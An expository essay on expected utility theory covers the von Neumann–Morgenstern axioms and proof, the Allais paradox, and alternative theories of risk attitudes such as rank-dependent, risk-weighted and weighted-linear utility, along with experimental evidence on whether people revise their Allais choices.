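# Expected utility under weaker axioms, and whether uncertainty can be valued for itself

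## What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem says and assumes

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and philosophy, of how to choose when the results of one's options are uncertain. An agent who follows it multiplies the value of each possible result of an option by its probability, adds up the products, and picks the option with the highest total. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its modern foundation in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They set out a few axioms, or conditions on preferences between gambles, in the first edition (1944). In the second (1947), they proved that any agent who meets those conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of a numerical utility function. Decision theorists have argued about the axioms ever since. Some deny that rationality requires all of them and have built theories that drop one or more.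 A related dispute is whether an agent may rationally like or dislike uncertainty itself, or care about the chances as such, apart from the possible outcomes.

The theorem answered a doubt, widespread at the time, that choices reveal anything more than an order of preference. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* attributes this doubt to "ordinalists" such as the economist Vilfredo Pareto. If someone picks tea over coffee and coffee over milk, the utilities 3, 2 and 1 fit those choices, and so do 100, 0 and −8. But a coin toss between tea and milk has an expected utility of 2 on the first scale, the same as coffee, and 46 on the second, far above coffee's 0. Without a way to choose between such scales, the advice to maximise expected utility has no content. Frank Ramsey realised in 1926 that choices under uncertainty provide the missing information, and von Neumann later found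 a simpler version of the idea.

### Outcomes, lotteries and mixtures

An outcome is what the agent finally gets, in as much detail as the agent's concerns require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has the example of an umbrella. Someone who takes it ends up dry but encumbered whatever the weather. Someone who leaves it at home ends up wet if it rains, and dry with free hands if it does not. "Dry" alone would be too coarse an outcome for a person who hates carrying things. The expected utility of an act A is then

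EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o),

where the sum runs over the outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of o given the act, and U(o) is its utility. Suppose dry with free hands has utility 1, dry but encumbered 0.8, and wet 0. Taking the umbrella scores 0.8, leaving it scores one minus the chance of rain, and so the umbrella is worth taking once that chance exceeds 20%. Where the 0.8 comes from is the question that the theorem settles.

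A lottery assigns known probabilities to outcomes. Suppose Nora enters a raffle with four possible outcomes, which she ranks from best to worst: a bicycle, a watch, a book and nothing. Ticket A gives an even chance of the watch or the book. Ticket B gives a 40% chance of the bicycle and otherwise nothing. A guaranteed watch is also a lottery, called a sure thing, with all the probability on one outcome. If a coin toss decides which ticket Nora receives, she faces a mixture of A and B, with a 20% chance of the bicycle, 25% of the watch, 25% of the book and 30% of nothing. In general, the mixture pA + (1−p)B gives each outcome x the probability p·A(x) + (1−p)·B(x).

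That definition makes a substantive assumption by treating the coin toss followed by a draw as the same lottery as a single draw with the same overall chances. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* states this assumption as a fifth axiom, "reduction of compound lotteries", but it is more commonly built into the notion of a lottery, which leaves the familiar four axioms. Either way, the theorem does not cover an agent who cares whether chance operates in one stage or two.

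### The four axioms

A ≽ B means that the agent ranks A at least as high as B, A ≻ B means that it strictly prefers A, and A ∼ B means that it is indifferent between them. The axioms apply to all lotteries A, B and C.

- Completeness: A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. Of any two lotteries the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then for some probability p strictly between 0 and 1, pA + (1−p)C ∼ B. Some mixture of the best and the worst of the three is exactly as good as the middle one.
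- Independence: for every p above 0 and up to 1, A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≽ pB + (1−p)C. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers.

Many presentations state continuity differently, requiring one mixture of A and C that is better than B and another that is worse. The two versions are equivalent given the other axioms. Both rule out an outcome so bad that no ordinary gain would justify any chance of it, however small.

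The theorem relies most heavily on the independence axiom. The argument for this axiom begins with the fact that a lottery yields only one of its prizes, so someone who gets A or B does not also get C. Goods bought together are different. How much a shopper wants milk may depend on whether there is tea to put it in, because the shopper takes both home. Since the prizes of a lottery are never combined in this way, Nora, who prefers the watch to the book, should also prefer an equal chance of the watch or the bicycle to an equal chance of the book or the bicycle.

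The independence axiom has to hold in both directions. An agent might prefer a guaranteed bicycle to every other lottery between the bicycle and nothing, but be indifferent among all the others, so that a 90% chance of the bicycle is no better than a 10% chance. Mixing never reverses this agent's preferences, but it erases some, which the "if and only if" in the axiom rules out. The agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and they satisfy continuity trivially because there are only two ranks. Yet no utility function can represent them, since any function that gives the bicycle more utility than nothing also gives the 90% chance a higher expected utility than the 10% chance.

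### The theorem and its proof

According to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to numbers such that, for all lotteries A and B, A ≽ B exactly when the expected value of u under A is at least as great as under B. The function u is unique up to scale and starting point, so any other function v whose expected value represents the same preferences has the form v(x) = a·u(x) + b, with a greater than zero.

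*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares this with temperature. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and 20 is 68, so it is meaningless to call the second temperature twice the first. Ratios of differences, however, are the same on both scales. Likewise, we can meaningfully say that the difference in utility between nothing and the watch is 70% of the difference between nothing and the bicycle, but not that the watch is twice as useful as the book.

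The proof that an agent who maximises expected utility satisfies the axioms is short. For such an agent, the expected utility of pA + (1−p)C is p·EU(A) + (1−p)·EU(C). When the agent compares this mixture with pB + (1−p)C, the term for C cancels, which gives independence. The other axioms follow from the properties of real numbers. The proof in the other direction, from the axioms to a utility function, takes four steps when there are finitely many outcomes.

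We first use completeness and transitivity to rank Nora's outcomes from best to worst, with the bicycle at the top and getting nothing at the bottom. We assign utility 1 to the bicycle and 0 to getting nothing. (If these two tie, she is indifferent between everything, and any constant utility function represents her preferences.) Let G(s) be the gamble that yields the bicycle with probability s and nothing otherwise.

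Independence then shows that a higher chance of the bicycle is always better. She prefers the bicycle to nothing, and mixing each with nothing in the same proportion preserves that preference, so G(s) ≻ nothing whenever s is above 0. Now take a probability t smaller than s. The gamble G(t) is a mixture of G(s) and nothing, with weight t/s on G(s). G(s) is also a mixture of G(s) with itself in the same proportion. The two mixtures differ only in the remaining part, where one has G(s) and the other has nothing. Since she prefers G(s) to nothing, G(s) ≻ G(t) by independence.

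Nora ranks the watch between the bicycle and nothing, so continuity implies that for some probability she is indifferent between the watch and a gamble that gives her the bicycle with that probability. There is only one such probability, because the previous step showed that she is never indifferent between G(s) and G(t) when s and t differ. We call this probability the utility of the watch. Suppose it is 0.7, and the same procedure gives 0.2 for the book.

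The last step is substitution. Ticket A offers an even chance of the watch or the book. By independence, Nora can replace the watch with G(0.7) and remain indifferent, and then do the same with the book and G(0.2). By transitivity, she is indifferent between ticket A and an even chance of G(0.7) or G(0.2). By the reduction assumption, that is a gamble on the bicycle with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45, which is the expected utility of the ticket. Any lottery L can be reduced to G(EU(L)) in the same way. Ticket B is already G(0.4). Since she always prefers the higher chance of the bicycle, she prefers A to B, and in general she ranks lotteries by their expected utilities.

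The utility function u is unique up to multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant. Suppose the expected value of another function v also represents her preferences. The watch is exactly as good as G(0.7), so v(watch) must equal 0.7·v(bicycle) + 0.3·v(nothing). The same equation holds for every outcome x, with u(x) in place of 0.7, and rearranging it gives v(x) = [v(bicycle) − v(nothing)]·u(x) + v(nothing). The factor in square brackets is positive because she prefers the bicycle to nothing.

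Researchers have also checked the theorem by computer. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018), in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, used Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every inference follows from stated rules. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, used a similar program, Lean 4. Li assumes the two-mixture version of continuity, and so has to derive the exact probability at which a person is indifferent between the gamble and the middle outcome. This is the greatest lower bound of the probabilities at which the gamble is preferred, because at that bound neither can be preferred to the other.

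However, Li's wording of the axiom contains a mistake. It says that whenever A ≽ B, B ≽ C and A ≻ C, some mixture of A and C is strictly better than B. If B is A itself, some mixture of A and C must be strictly better than A, but independence makes every such mixture strictly worse. So only an agent who is indifferent between all lotteries can satisfy Li's axioms as written. Requiring A ≻ B and B ≻ C fixes this. A machine check guarantees that the conclusion follows from the axioms, but someone still has to read the axioms. The Isabelle proof is the better authority for the theorem itself.

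### What the utility function is

The theorem does not require the agent to calculate. Nora may pick tickets by feel, and if her picks fit the axioms, a utility function exists that describes them.

Her utilities also come from her preferences between gambles, not from an earlier measurement of how much she would enjoy a watch. The figure 0.7 means only that she would trade a guaranteed watch for a 70% chance of the bicycle, but not for a lower chance. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes the method as applying the rule of expected utility backwards, from choices to desires. The method can fail, so it does not make everyone a maximiser by definition. An agent might rank the watch below the bicycle and still prefer a sure watch to every gamble between the bicycle and nothing, however favourable. Such an agent violates continuity, and the procedure finds no number for the watch.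 The method also covers only known probabilities, and leaves open how to evaluate options whose probabilities nobody can state.

The textbook argument from the theorem to a rule of rational choice needs two further premises: that a rational agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, and that the function in the theorem is the agent's true utility function. The second premise gets less attention but matters just as much. Suppose Nora judges, on reflection, that the watch is only half as good as the bicycle, yet demands a 70% chance of the bicycle before she will give up a sure watch. The theorem still assigns the watch a utility of 0.7. Anyone who thinks utility measures how good things are for her will say that this number conflates the goodness of the watch with her caution. Those who treat utility as a summary of preference will reply that the number represents only her preferences.

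The theory allows for some caution. The theorem puts no limit on how utility depends on money, and Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that each extra coin adds less utility than the one before. Suppose a person's utility for a sum of money is its square root, and they can stake their entire savings of $1,000 on a 20% chance of $10,000. On average the bet pays $2,000, twice the stake. Its expected utility is 0.2 × 100 = 20, while keeping the savings has a utility of about 31.6. This person therefore turns down the bet, and satisfies all four axioms.

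### Three ways of disliking uncertainty

A person can refuse favourable bets without disliking uncertainty as such. People who say they "dislike uncertainty" may mean that each additional unit of a good matters less to them. Because the tenth loaf matters less than the first, a gamble that might leave the agent with no loaves or with twenty is worse than a guaranteed ten, and the curve of the utility function accounts for the whole preference.

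Uncertainty may also interfere with planning. Someone who does not know whether next year's job will be in Oslo or Lisbon cannot sign a lease or enrol a child in school. This person lacks the instrumental value of information, which is the benefit of being able to act on what one knows. The theory can account for this too, provided that the outcomes include the lost deposit and the missed enrolment date.

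The remaining possibility is to care about uncertainty for itself. This means caring about being uncertain, or about the chances, apart from the outcomes and any use one could make of knowing them. The theorem does not allow for this attitude, because a lottery's expected utility depends only on the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities, not on how widely they are spread. Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked that a specific utility of gambling could not be formulated within their axioms without contradiction.

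A single choice can never reveal that someone values certainty for itself, because some utility for the sure prize will always explain the choice, but a pair of choices can. Suppose Otto values the bicycle at 1, the watch at 0.65 and nothing at 0. He scores each lottery by its average value and adds 0.1 to any sure thing because he likes certainty. A guaranteed watch scores 0.75 and a 70% chance of the bicycle scores 0.70, so he takes the watch. If the chances are halved, a 50% chance of the watch scores 0.325 and a 35% chance of the bicycle scores 0.35, so he switches to the bicycle. The second pair is the first pair with each option mixed evenly with nothing, so Otto violates independence. No utility function fits both choices, because the watch would have to be worth more than a 70% chance of the bicycle to explain the first and less to explain the second. The economist Maurice Allais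 made related choices famous, and they led to theories that replace the plain average with some other rule.

### Stochastic dominance and the money pump

Otto's taste for certainty is also too crude to make a good case for such preferences. He prefers a guaranteed watch, which scores 0.75, to a ticket that gives the watch with probability 0.9 and the bicycle with probability 0.1, which scores 0.685, even though the worst the ticket can bring is a watch. This violates stochastic dominance, a much weaker requirement than independence that most critics of independence want to keep. One lottery stochastically dominates another when it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of outcome, and a higher chance for some level. The comparison for two other raffle tickets follows.

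| Chance of getting at least | the book | the watch | the bicycle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First ticket | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Second ticket | 70% | 50% | 20% |

The first ticket dominates the second. Expected utility always ranks a dominant ticket higher, which is easiest to see by adding up utility in steps. With Nora's utilities, getting the book adds 0.2, moving up from the book to the watch adds 0.5, and moving up from the watch to the bicycle adds 0.3. A ticket's expected utility is the sum of these steps, each multiplied by the chance of getting at least that far. The first ticket comes to 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.50, and the second to 0.45. Other utilities would change the size of the steps, but the first ticket would still rank higher as long as the order of the prizes stayed the same.

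*Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) presents stochastic dominance as a normative standard for rational choice, but notes that it yields only a partial ordering. It does not rank a guaranteed watch against a 70% chance of the bicycle, because the first gives the better chance of at least a watch and the second gives the better chance of a bicycle. This leaves room for attitudes to risk that expected utility excludes and that are less clumsy than Otto's.

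Transitivity has its own defence, the money pump, which is a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave the agent worse off for certain. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes Maurice, who prefers staying at home to going to Rome, because sightseeing bores him, and prefers Rome to the mountains, because the mountains frighten him. But he prefers the mountains to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. Suppose he holds a ticket to the mountains. He pays a euro to exchange it for the trip to Rome, another euro to exchange Rome for staying at home, and a third to exchange home for the mountains. He now has the same ticket and three fewer euros, and his preferences allow him to repeat the trades.

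The argument assumes that Maurice considers each offer without anticipating later ones. If he foresaw the whole series, he might refuse the first trade, although defenders of transitivity have designed more elaborate money pumps for agents who look ahead. His preferences also cause a problem without any trading. If he is offered all three holidays at once, whichever one he chooses, there is another he likes better.

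A different reply is redescription, which saves an axiom from a counterexample by describing the outcomes more finely. Staying at home is cowardly if Maurice has turned down the mountains, but not if he has turned down Rome. If these count as two different outcomes, his preferences are transitive. From best to worst, he ranks home without cowardice, Rome, the mountains, and home with cowardice. The reply is plausible here because Maurice cares about cowardice. If we also allowed redescription for differences the agent does not care about, we could excuse any cycle, and transitivity would rule out nothing.

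Some theories drop transitivity, and *Nonlinear Preferences and Utility Theory* (Fishburn, 1988) devotes a chapter to one family of them, but few researchers have pursued them. Nearly all the cases below keep transitivity and instead challenge completeness, continuity, independence or the description of outcomes.

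## The Allais choices and theories that weaken independence

The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample to the independence axiom in 1953. It consists of two choices. In a common modern version, the first is between 1 million dollars for sure and a gamble with a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing (the "99% gamble", after its total chance of winning). The second is between an 11% chance of 1 million (the "11% gamble") and a 10% chance of 5 million (the "10% gamble"), with nothing otherwise. Many people choose the sure million over the 99% gamble, and the 10% gamble over the 11% gamble.

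The philosopher Lara Buchak explains the reasoning behind this pattern in *Risk and Tradeoffs*. In the second choice, the worst result is nothing under either option, and a 10% chance is hardly smaller than an 11% chance, so people choose the larger prize. In the first choice, one option guarantees a million, and for them a chance of 5 million does not make up for the risk of getting nothing.

No utility function fits both choices. Since the scale of utility is arbitrary, we can set the utility of winning nothing to 0 and that of winning 1 million to 1, and write x for the utility of winning 5 million. A person who maximises expected utility prefers the sure million only if 1 > 0.1x + 0.89, so x must be below 1.1. They prefer the 10% gamble only if 0.1x > 0.11, so x must be above 1.1. This holds however quickly the person's utility for money levels off, because x stands for whatever 5 million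 is worth to them.

The conflict with independence is easier to see if a draw from 100 numbered tickets settles every gamble.

| Prize in millions | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sure million | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 99% gamble | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 11% gamble | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% gamble | 0 | 5 | 0 |

In each choice, both options give the same prize on tickets 12–100. The two choices are identical on tickets 1–11, so they differ only in that shared prize. As Stefánsson explains in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, independence requires that preferences between lotteries depend only on the features that differ between them. Changing the shared prize therefore shouldn't change which option a person prefers.

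At a symposium in Paris in 1952, Allais put choices of this kind to Leonard Savage, who was extending expected utility theory to subjective probabilities. Savage chose as most people do, but on reflection he reversed one of his choices, and he later said that he had corrected an error. Allais did not think the original choices were mistaken. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, stresses that Allais meant the example as an argument about how a rational person may choose, not as a finding about how people actually choose.

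### Weighting chances by rank

A theory can fit the Allais choices by letting people weight prizes by something other than their probabilities. According to *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* (2007), the most common explanation is that people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. The 1% chance of nothing then counts for more than 1%. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed this weighting in prospect theory, their 1979 account of how people actually choose.

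But a rule that transforms the probability of each prize separately can violate stochastic dominance. Suppose the weight of a prize is the square of its probability, and utility equals money. A coin toss between $100 and $101 then scores 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 101, or about $50. The rule ranks the toss below a sure $100, even though the toss always pays at least $100.

John Quiggin avoided this fault in 1982 by transforming the chance of getting at least a given prize. Quiggin's rule adds up utility in steps, as in the comparison of raffle tickets, but first passes each chance through a function r. For a gamble with prizes x₁ to xₙ, ordered from worst to best, the value is

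V = u(x₁) + Σ r(P(at least xᵢ)) · [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)],

where the sum runs from i = 2 to n. The function r never decreases, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. Economists call this rank-dependent utility, because the weight of a prize depends on its place in the order. Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility uses the same formula. Quiggin took the probabilities as given, whereas Buchak uses the agent's own degrees of belief and defends the rule as an account of rational choice.

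Buchak's example is a gamble that pays $1 with probability ½, $2 with probability ¼ and $4 with probability ¼. The agent is certain of $1, has a ½ chance of at least $1 more, and has a ¼ chance of a further $2. If utility equals money, the expected utility is 1 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 2. With r(p) = p², the value falls to 1 + ¼ × 1 + 1/16 × 2 = 1.375.

If r(p) = p, the rule is expected utility. If r is convex (its graph bends upward, like that of p²), an uncertain improvement gets a weight smaller than its probability. An agent who follows the rule is then cautious even if each extra dollar adds the same utility. In the extreme case, r is 0 for every probability below 1, and the agent considers only the worst prize. As long as r is strictly increasing, the rule respects stochastic dominance, because a better chance of reaching some level always adds value.

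In a review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*, Ahmed applies this caution to a coin toss that wins or loses $1. With r(p) = p² and utility equal to money, the bet is worth −1 + 2 × 0.25 = −0.5, so the agent would pay up to 50 cents to avoid it. The bet would become acceptable if the loss were reduced by 67 cents or the prize were raised by $2. An expected utility maximiser with the same utility for money would value an extra dollar equally on either side of the coin.

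The function p² also produces the Allais choices. Let the utilities again be 0, 1 and x. The sure million is worth 1. The 99% gamble gives a 99% chance of at least 1 million and a 10% chance of going on to 5 million, so its value is

0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × (x − 1) = 0.9801 + 0.01(x − 1),

which is less than 1 when x is below 2.99. The 11% gamble is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and the 10% gamble is worth 0.1² × x = 0.01x, so the agent prefers the 10% gamble when x is above 1.21. Any x between 1.21 and 2.99 therefore gives the Allais pattern.

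This range leaves out x = 5. An agent with r(p) = p² whose utility equals money would choose the chance at 5 million both times, so with this risk function the Allais pattern also requires some diminishing marginal utility. The more cautious function p³ widens the range to between 1.33 and 30.7, which includes x = 5. A suitable x exists whenever r(0.11) − r(0.1) is less than 1 − r(0.99), meaning that the step from 99% to 100% adds more weight than the step from 10% to 11%. Every strictly convex function meets this condition. Under expected utility both steps add 0.01, so no value of x works.

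### The part of independence that survives

Rank-dependent theories keep independence only among comonotonic gambles. Two gambles are comonotonic if no state is better than another under the first and worse under the second. In the Allais table, the 99% gamble pays more on ticket 50 than on ticket 1, while the 11% gamble pays more on ticket 1 than on ticket 50. The restricted axiom therefore does not link the two choices, and the Allais pattern does not violate it.

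Buchak formulates the restriction in terms of tradeoffs. Imagine an agent with the following preferences between gambles on a fair coin.

| One gamble (heads / tails) | Another gamble (heads / tails) | Preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 / $150 | $0 / $170 | Indifferent |
| $110 / $150 | $100 / $170 | Indifferent |
| $10 / $50 | $0 / $70 | Indifferent |
| $110 / $50 | $100 / $70 | Prefers $100 / $70 |

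An extra $10 on heads makes up for tails paying $150 instead of $170, whether heads starts at $0 or $100. Under expected utility theory, the two $10 improvements therefore have the same utility. The improvement from $0 to $10 also makes up for tails paying $50 instead of $70, so the improvement from $100 to $110 should too. The agent should therefore be indifferent between getting $110 on heads and $50 on tails and getting $100 on heads and $70 on tails.

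But the agent may have a reason to treat that comparison differently. With $110 / $50, the better side of the coin gains and the worse side loses, which is the reverse of what happens everywhere else in the table. An agent whose utility equals money and for whom r(½) = ⅓ has the preferences in the table. Buchak compares this with taking $20 from the best-off person to give $10 to the worst-off. Someone can approve of that without approving of a transfer in the opposite direction.

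The preferences in the table might instead come from pessimism, if the agent believed that a side of the coin becomes more likely when it carries the worse prize. Buchak excludes this with another axiom, which says that if the agent would rather put a better prize on one event than on another, it must do so whatever the rest of the gamble contains. This gives the agent stable beliefs about how likely the events are. From these and some more technical axioms, Buchak proves a representation theorem in which the agent's preferences determine its probabilities and risk function uniquely, and its utilities up to a choice of scale and starting point. As in the von Neumann–Morgenstern result, preferences fix how large one difference in utility is compared with another, but a second function now describes the agent's caution.

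### Betweenness and weighted-linear utility

The economists Soo Hong Chew and Eddie Dekel developed a different response in the 1980s. Their theories keep a condition called betweenness: if A is at least as good as B, every mixture of the two is no better than A and no worse than B. An agent who is indifferent between A and B must then be indifferent to letting a coin decide between them. Betweenness follows from independence but is much weaker, because it covers only mixtures of the two lotteries with each other, not with a third. The Allais choices do not violate it, since neither choice includes a mixture of its own options.

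Risk-weighted expected utility violates betweenness. With r(p) = p² and utility equal to money, a coin toss between $100 and nothing is as good as a sure $25. If a second coin decides between that gamble and the $25, the resulting lottery gives $100 with probability 25%, $25 with probability 50% and nothing with probability 25%. Its value is 0.75² × 25 + 0.25² × 75 = 18.75, so the agent would pay up to $6.25 to avoid a random choice between two options it ranks equally. Bottomley and Williamson (2024), in *Rational risk-aversion*, count this against Buchak's theory and argue that betweenness is a compelling requirement that philosophers have overlooked.

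Dekel showed that if betweenness replaces independence, all lotteries that are equally good can still share a utility function, and expected utility describes the agent's preferences at that level. The function may differ at higher or lower levels. On a diagram of all the lotteries over three prizes, the lines connecting equally good lotteries are still straight, as under expected utility, but they need not be parallel.

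Weighted-linear utility is one of the simplest theories of this kind. Chew studied it in economics, and Bottomley and Williamson reinterpret it as a theory of rational choice. Each outcome has a weight w(x) as well as a utility, and the value of a lottery is

V = Σ p(x) · w(x) · u(x) / Σ p(x) · w(x).

If all the weights are equal, this is expected utility. A cautious agent gives bad outcomes more weight. Suppose getting nothing has weight 10 and each of the Allais prizes has weight 1. The 99% gamble is then worth (0.89 + 0.1x) / 1.09, so the agent prefers the sure million when x is below 2. The 11% gamble is worth 0.11 / 9.01 and the 10% gamble is worth 0.1x / 9.1, so the agent prefers the 10% gamble when x is above about 1.11. The Allais pattern therefore appears for any x between about 1.11 and 2.

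In this theory the value of a mixture is always a weighted average of the values of its parts, so betweenness holds. A limited form of independence also holds. If A and B are equally good, an agent who replaces A with B in a mixture with a third lottery C may have to adjust the proportions to stay indifferent, but the same adjustment works for every C.

The theory also allows caution to vary with the stakes. Bottomley and Williamson object that expected utility and Buchak's rule both require risk to matter in the same way for loose change and for millions. In Buchak's formula, for example, r(½) is the same number for both. However, some choices of weights in the more flexible theory violate stochastic dominance, whereas Buchak's rule satisfies it for every strictly increasing r.

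### Different caution for different goods

In rank-dependent theories, if an agent is indifferent between two prizes when each is certain, swapping one for the other in a gamble still makes no difference. *Pure Risk* (Dillenberger and Lu 2026) drops this part of independence. Its example is a traveller who finds a holiday in Rome as good as $3,000, one in New York as good as $2,950 and one in Barcelona as good as $2,800. The traveller is neutral about monetary risk, so a coin toss between $3,000 and $2,800 is worth $2,900 to them. Yet they prefer a coin toss between Rome and Barcelona to a sure trip to New York, because uncertainty about which city they will visit bothers them less than uncertainty about money.

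Dillenberger and Lu divide the prizes into domains. The value of a gamble is

V = Σ P(D) · φ_D⁻¹( Σ q_D(x) · φ_D(u(x)) ),

where P(D) is the chance that the prize comes from domain D and q_D(x) is the chance of x given that it does. The function φ_D represents the agent's attitude to risk within the domain. The inner sum is an ordinary expected utility, and the inverse function converts the result back to a scale that all the domains share.

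Suppose $2,800 has utility 0, $2,950 has 0.75 and $3,000 has 1, and that φ(t) = t for money and φ(t) = t⁴ for cities. The coin toss between Rome and Barcelona is then worth the fourth root of ½, about 0.84, which is more than New York's 0.75 and corresponds to about $2,968. Independence holds within each domain, and also between domains as long as the gamble inside each domain stays the same.

The same traveller could treat mountain holidays like money and value a coin toss between the Rockies, worth $3,000, and the Alps, worth $2,800, at just $2,900. Dillenberger and Lu show that, except in some special cases, an observer can identify an agent's domains from choices among lotteries with at most three prizes. If health insurance and investments belong to the same domain, the observer can use a measure of the agent's caution in choosing insurance to predict how the agent will invest.

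The theory does not explain the Allais choices, because every prize in them is money, although Dillenberger and Lu note that one could extend it to allow Allais-type behaviour within a domain. It also allows violations of stochastic dominance between domains. A coin toss between $3,001 and $2,801 gives at least as good a chance as the Rome–Barcelona gamble of reaching any level of outcome, and a better chance of reaching some levels. Yet the traveller values the coin toss at only $2,901 and prefers the gamble between cities. Whether this is irrational depends on whether uncertainty about cities differs from uncertainty about money in a way that the ranking of sure prizes leaves out.

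### Risk as a question about means and ends

Buchak's defence of the Allais choices starts from two people who would both rather have $50 than a coin toss between $100 and nothing. Alice needs $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather be sure of $50 than risk having nothing. Expected utility theory can represent both preferences only by assuming that extra money matters less and less to each person. That assumption fits this one choice, but it leads to predictions about Bob's other choices that may be false.

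The economist Matthew Rabin showed how far off such predictions can be. Suppose an expected utility maximiser turns down a coin toss between losing $100 and gaining $105 whenever their lifetime wealth is below $350,000. If their utility for money never becomes steeper as they get richer, then with $340,000 they must also turn down a coin toss between losing $4,000 and gaining $635,670. Turning down the first bet seems common, but hardly anyone would turn down the second.

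Buchak holds that agents choosing means to their ends must decide for themselves how to trade a guarantee of something fairly good against a chance of something much better. This decision is separate from judging how much each end matters and how likely each action is to bring it about, so two people can agree on every utility and every probability and still disagree about which gamble serves their aims better. Under expected utility theory, everyone must rank gambles by their average utility, weighted by probability. Buchak thinks rationality permits other ways of making the trade-off, just as it permits different tastes and beliefs.

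On Buchak's account, Bob cares only about getting good outcomes, but gives more weight to how things go in the worse cases. His risk function describes this weighting, not a desire to avoid risk that he balances against his desire for money. Allais's own theory was closer to treating risk as something bad to weigh against money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as expected utility plus a term for riskiness, which depends on how widely the utilities are spread and how lopsided the spread is. An agent of this kind dislikes uncertainty for itself.

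Defenders of expected utility reply that Buchak counts the same concern twice. Anything that makes ending up with nothing especially bad, such as disappointment or a missed bus, should already be part of the utility of that outcome, so giving the outcome extra weight would penalise it again. On this view, if falling from $50 to nothing would be a greater loss to Bob than rising from $50 to $100 would be a gain, his utility for money is not a straight line after all. If the two are equal, he has no reason to refuse the coin toss. The textbook chapter *Risk* argues for the underlying principle simply, saying that a rule for decisions should take every possible outcome into account and weigh each in proportion to its probability.

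This objection works against someone who includes the pain of disappointment in their utilities and then applies a convex risk function because of the same pain. It works less well against Bob, because in Buchak's theorem a single set of preferences determines both the utility function and the risk function, so a preference for safety is not counted twice. Bob can also accept that the loss and the gain are equal in size. He denies the dilemma's assumption that equal size and equal probability must give them equal weight in his choice.

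Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues instead that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. The usual method is to redescribe the outcomes, for instance by treating "nothing, with regret at having refused a sure million" as a different outcome from plain "nothing". This preserves the expected utility formula, but redescription needs the same limits here as in the defence of transitivity.

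Ahmed defends independence more directly, with a principle about events. If one option is at least as good as another whether or not some event happens, and strictly better in one of those two cases, then it should be better overall. The Allais choices violate this principle when the draw is divided into tickets 1–11 and tickets 12–100. Buchak accepts the principle only for ticket-by-ticket comparisons. Applied that way, it doesn't favor either option, because the 99% gamble is worse than the sure million on ticket 1 and better on tickets 2–11.

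Ahmed finds this restriction hard to believe. Suppose you prefer one lottery ticket to another and are offered a choice between two bets on a coin toss. Both pay the same fixed prize on tails, but on heads the first pays the ticket you prefer and the second pays the other ticket. It seems obvious that you should choose the first bet, yet Buchak's theory allows a rational agent to choose the second.

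The example is persuasive, but it is just a simple case of independence, so it cannot convince someone who has considered the axiom and rejected it. Buchak can answer that a sure million was attractive partly because it was guaranteed, and that an 11% chance of a million guarantees nothing. Partly because such exchanges end without agreement, much of the debate has turned to what the Allais agent does when choices come in sequence.

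### Whether people stand by the Allais choices

If Savage was right to treat his Allais choices as a mistake, other people should correct theirs once they understand the axiom. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested this in 1974 with 29 subjects, who made hypothetical choices and then read an argument against what they had chosen. Few subjects changed their answers after reading it.

The sample was small and nobody was paid according to their choices. A later repetition at the University of Osnabrück used 147 subjects and real payments. Before reading any argument, 59% of the subjects satisfied independence, and the violations were split about evenly between the Allais choices and the opposite ones. Subjects who had violated independence then read Savage's argument for it, the others read Allais's argument against it, and everyone chose again. The overall rate of violation hardly changed, but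 50 subjects now made the Allais choices and only 11 made the opposite ones.

Of the 60 subjects who read Savage's argument, 32 switched to choices that satisfy independence, and of the 87 who read Allais's, 31 switched to the Allais pattern. Reflection mostly removed the violations that nobody has a good argument for. The absence of a pattern in the first round also shows that the effect is fragile. How often it appears depends on the prizes and probabilities that experimenters use.

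Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, reached a conclusion closer to Savage's. They showed 110 subjects, mostly students, a series of abstract rules and asked whether they wanted each rule used to make choices for them. The rules included independence and five other standard axioms, along with an opposite version of each. The subjects then made 33 choices between lotteries selected to provoke violations. Finally, they saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had adopted, and could change either, both or neither.

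Of the subjects, 83% adopted independence and only 14% adopted its opposite. Yet 75% of those who adopted independence later violated it. When they saw the conflict, they changed their lottery choices in 34% of cases, gave up the axiom in 16% and left the inconsistency alone in 47%. Across all six axioms, subjects changed their lottery choices in 47% of violations and rejected the axiom in 13%. These combined results are the main basis for the conclusion that violations are often mistakes, and the evidence is weaker for independence alone.

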